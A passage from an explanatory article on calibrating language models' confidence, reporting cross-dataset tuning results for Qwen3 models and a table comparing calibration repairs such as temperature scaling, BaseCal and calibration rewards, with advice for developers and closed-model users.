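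Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to other datasets by tuning Qwen3 models on 500 examples from one dataset and testing them on a related one. ECE fell from 0.07–0.19 to below 0.05 for models tuned on everyday reasoning and tested on school science, and from 0.15–0.23 to 0.07–0.12 for models tuned on one set of safety judgements and tested on another. Part of the improvement probably came from having the tuned models answer without reasoning first, because no chain-of-thought had settled the answer in advance.

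### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Access needed | Labels needed | Results on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Token probabilities | Graded answers | Often poor if accuracy changes |
| Adaptive temperature | Hidden states and logits | Instructions with good responses | ECE fell in all nine tests, sometimes only slightly |
| BaseCal-ReEval | The base model's probabilities | None | Nothing to fit, but large errors on hard questions |
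| BaseCal-Proj | Hidden states, plus the base model to fit the map | None | About as good as on familiar questions |
| Calibration reward | Ability to train the model | Questions with answers | ECE of 0.21, against 0.46 with the ordinary reward |
| Supervised tuning | Ability to train the model | Questions with answers | Good on closely related tasks |

These results come from different models and confidence measures, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Fitting a temperature is the easiest option for a developer who has graded answers to the kind of question users will ask. BaseCal suits open models when graded answers are scarce. If the scores rank answers poorly, only methods that do more than rescale them can help, and training is the most direct of these.

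Users of closed models have fewer options. They can present an answer as their own before asking the model for its confidence, which requires only text access. If they have some graded answers, they can also rescale the stated percentages, but answers given the same percentage will remain tied.
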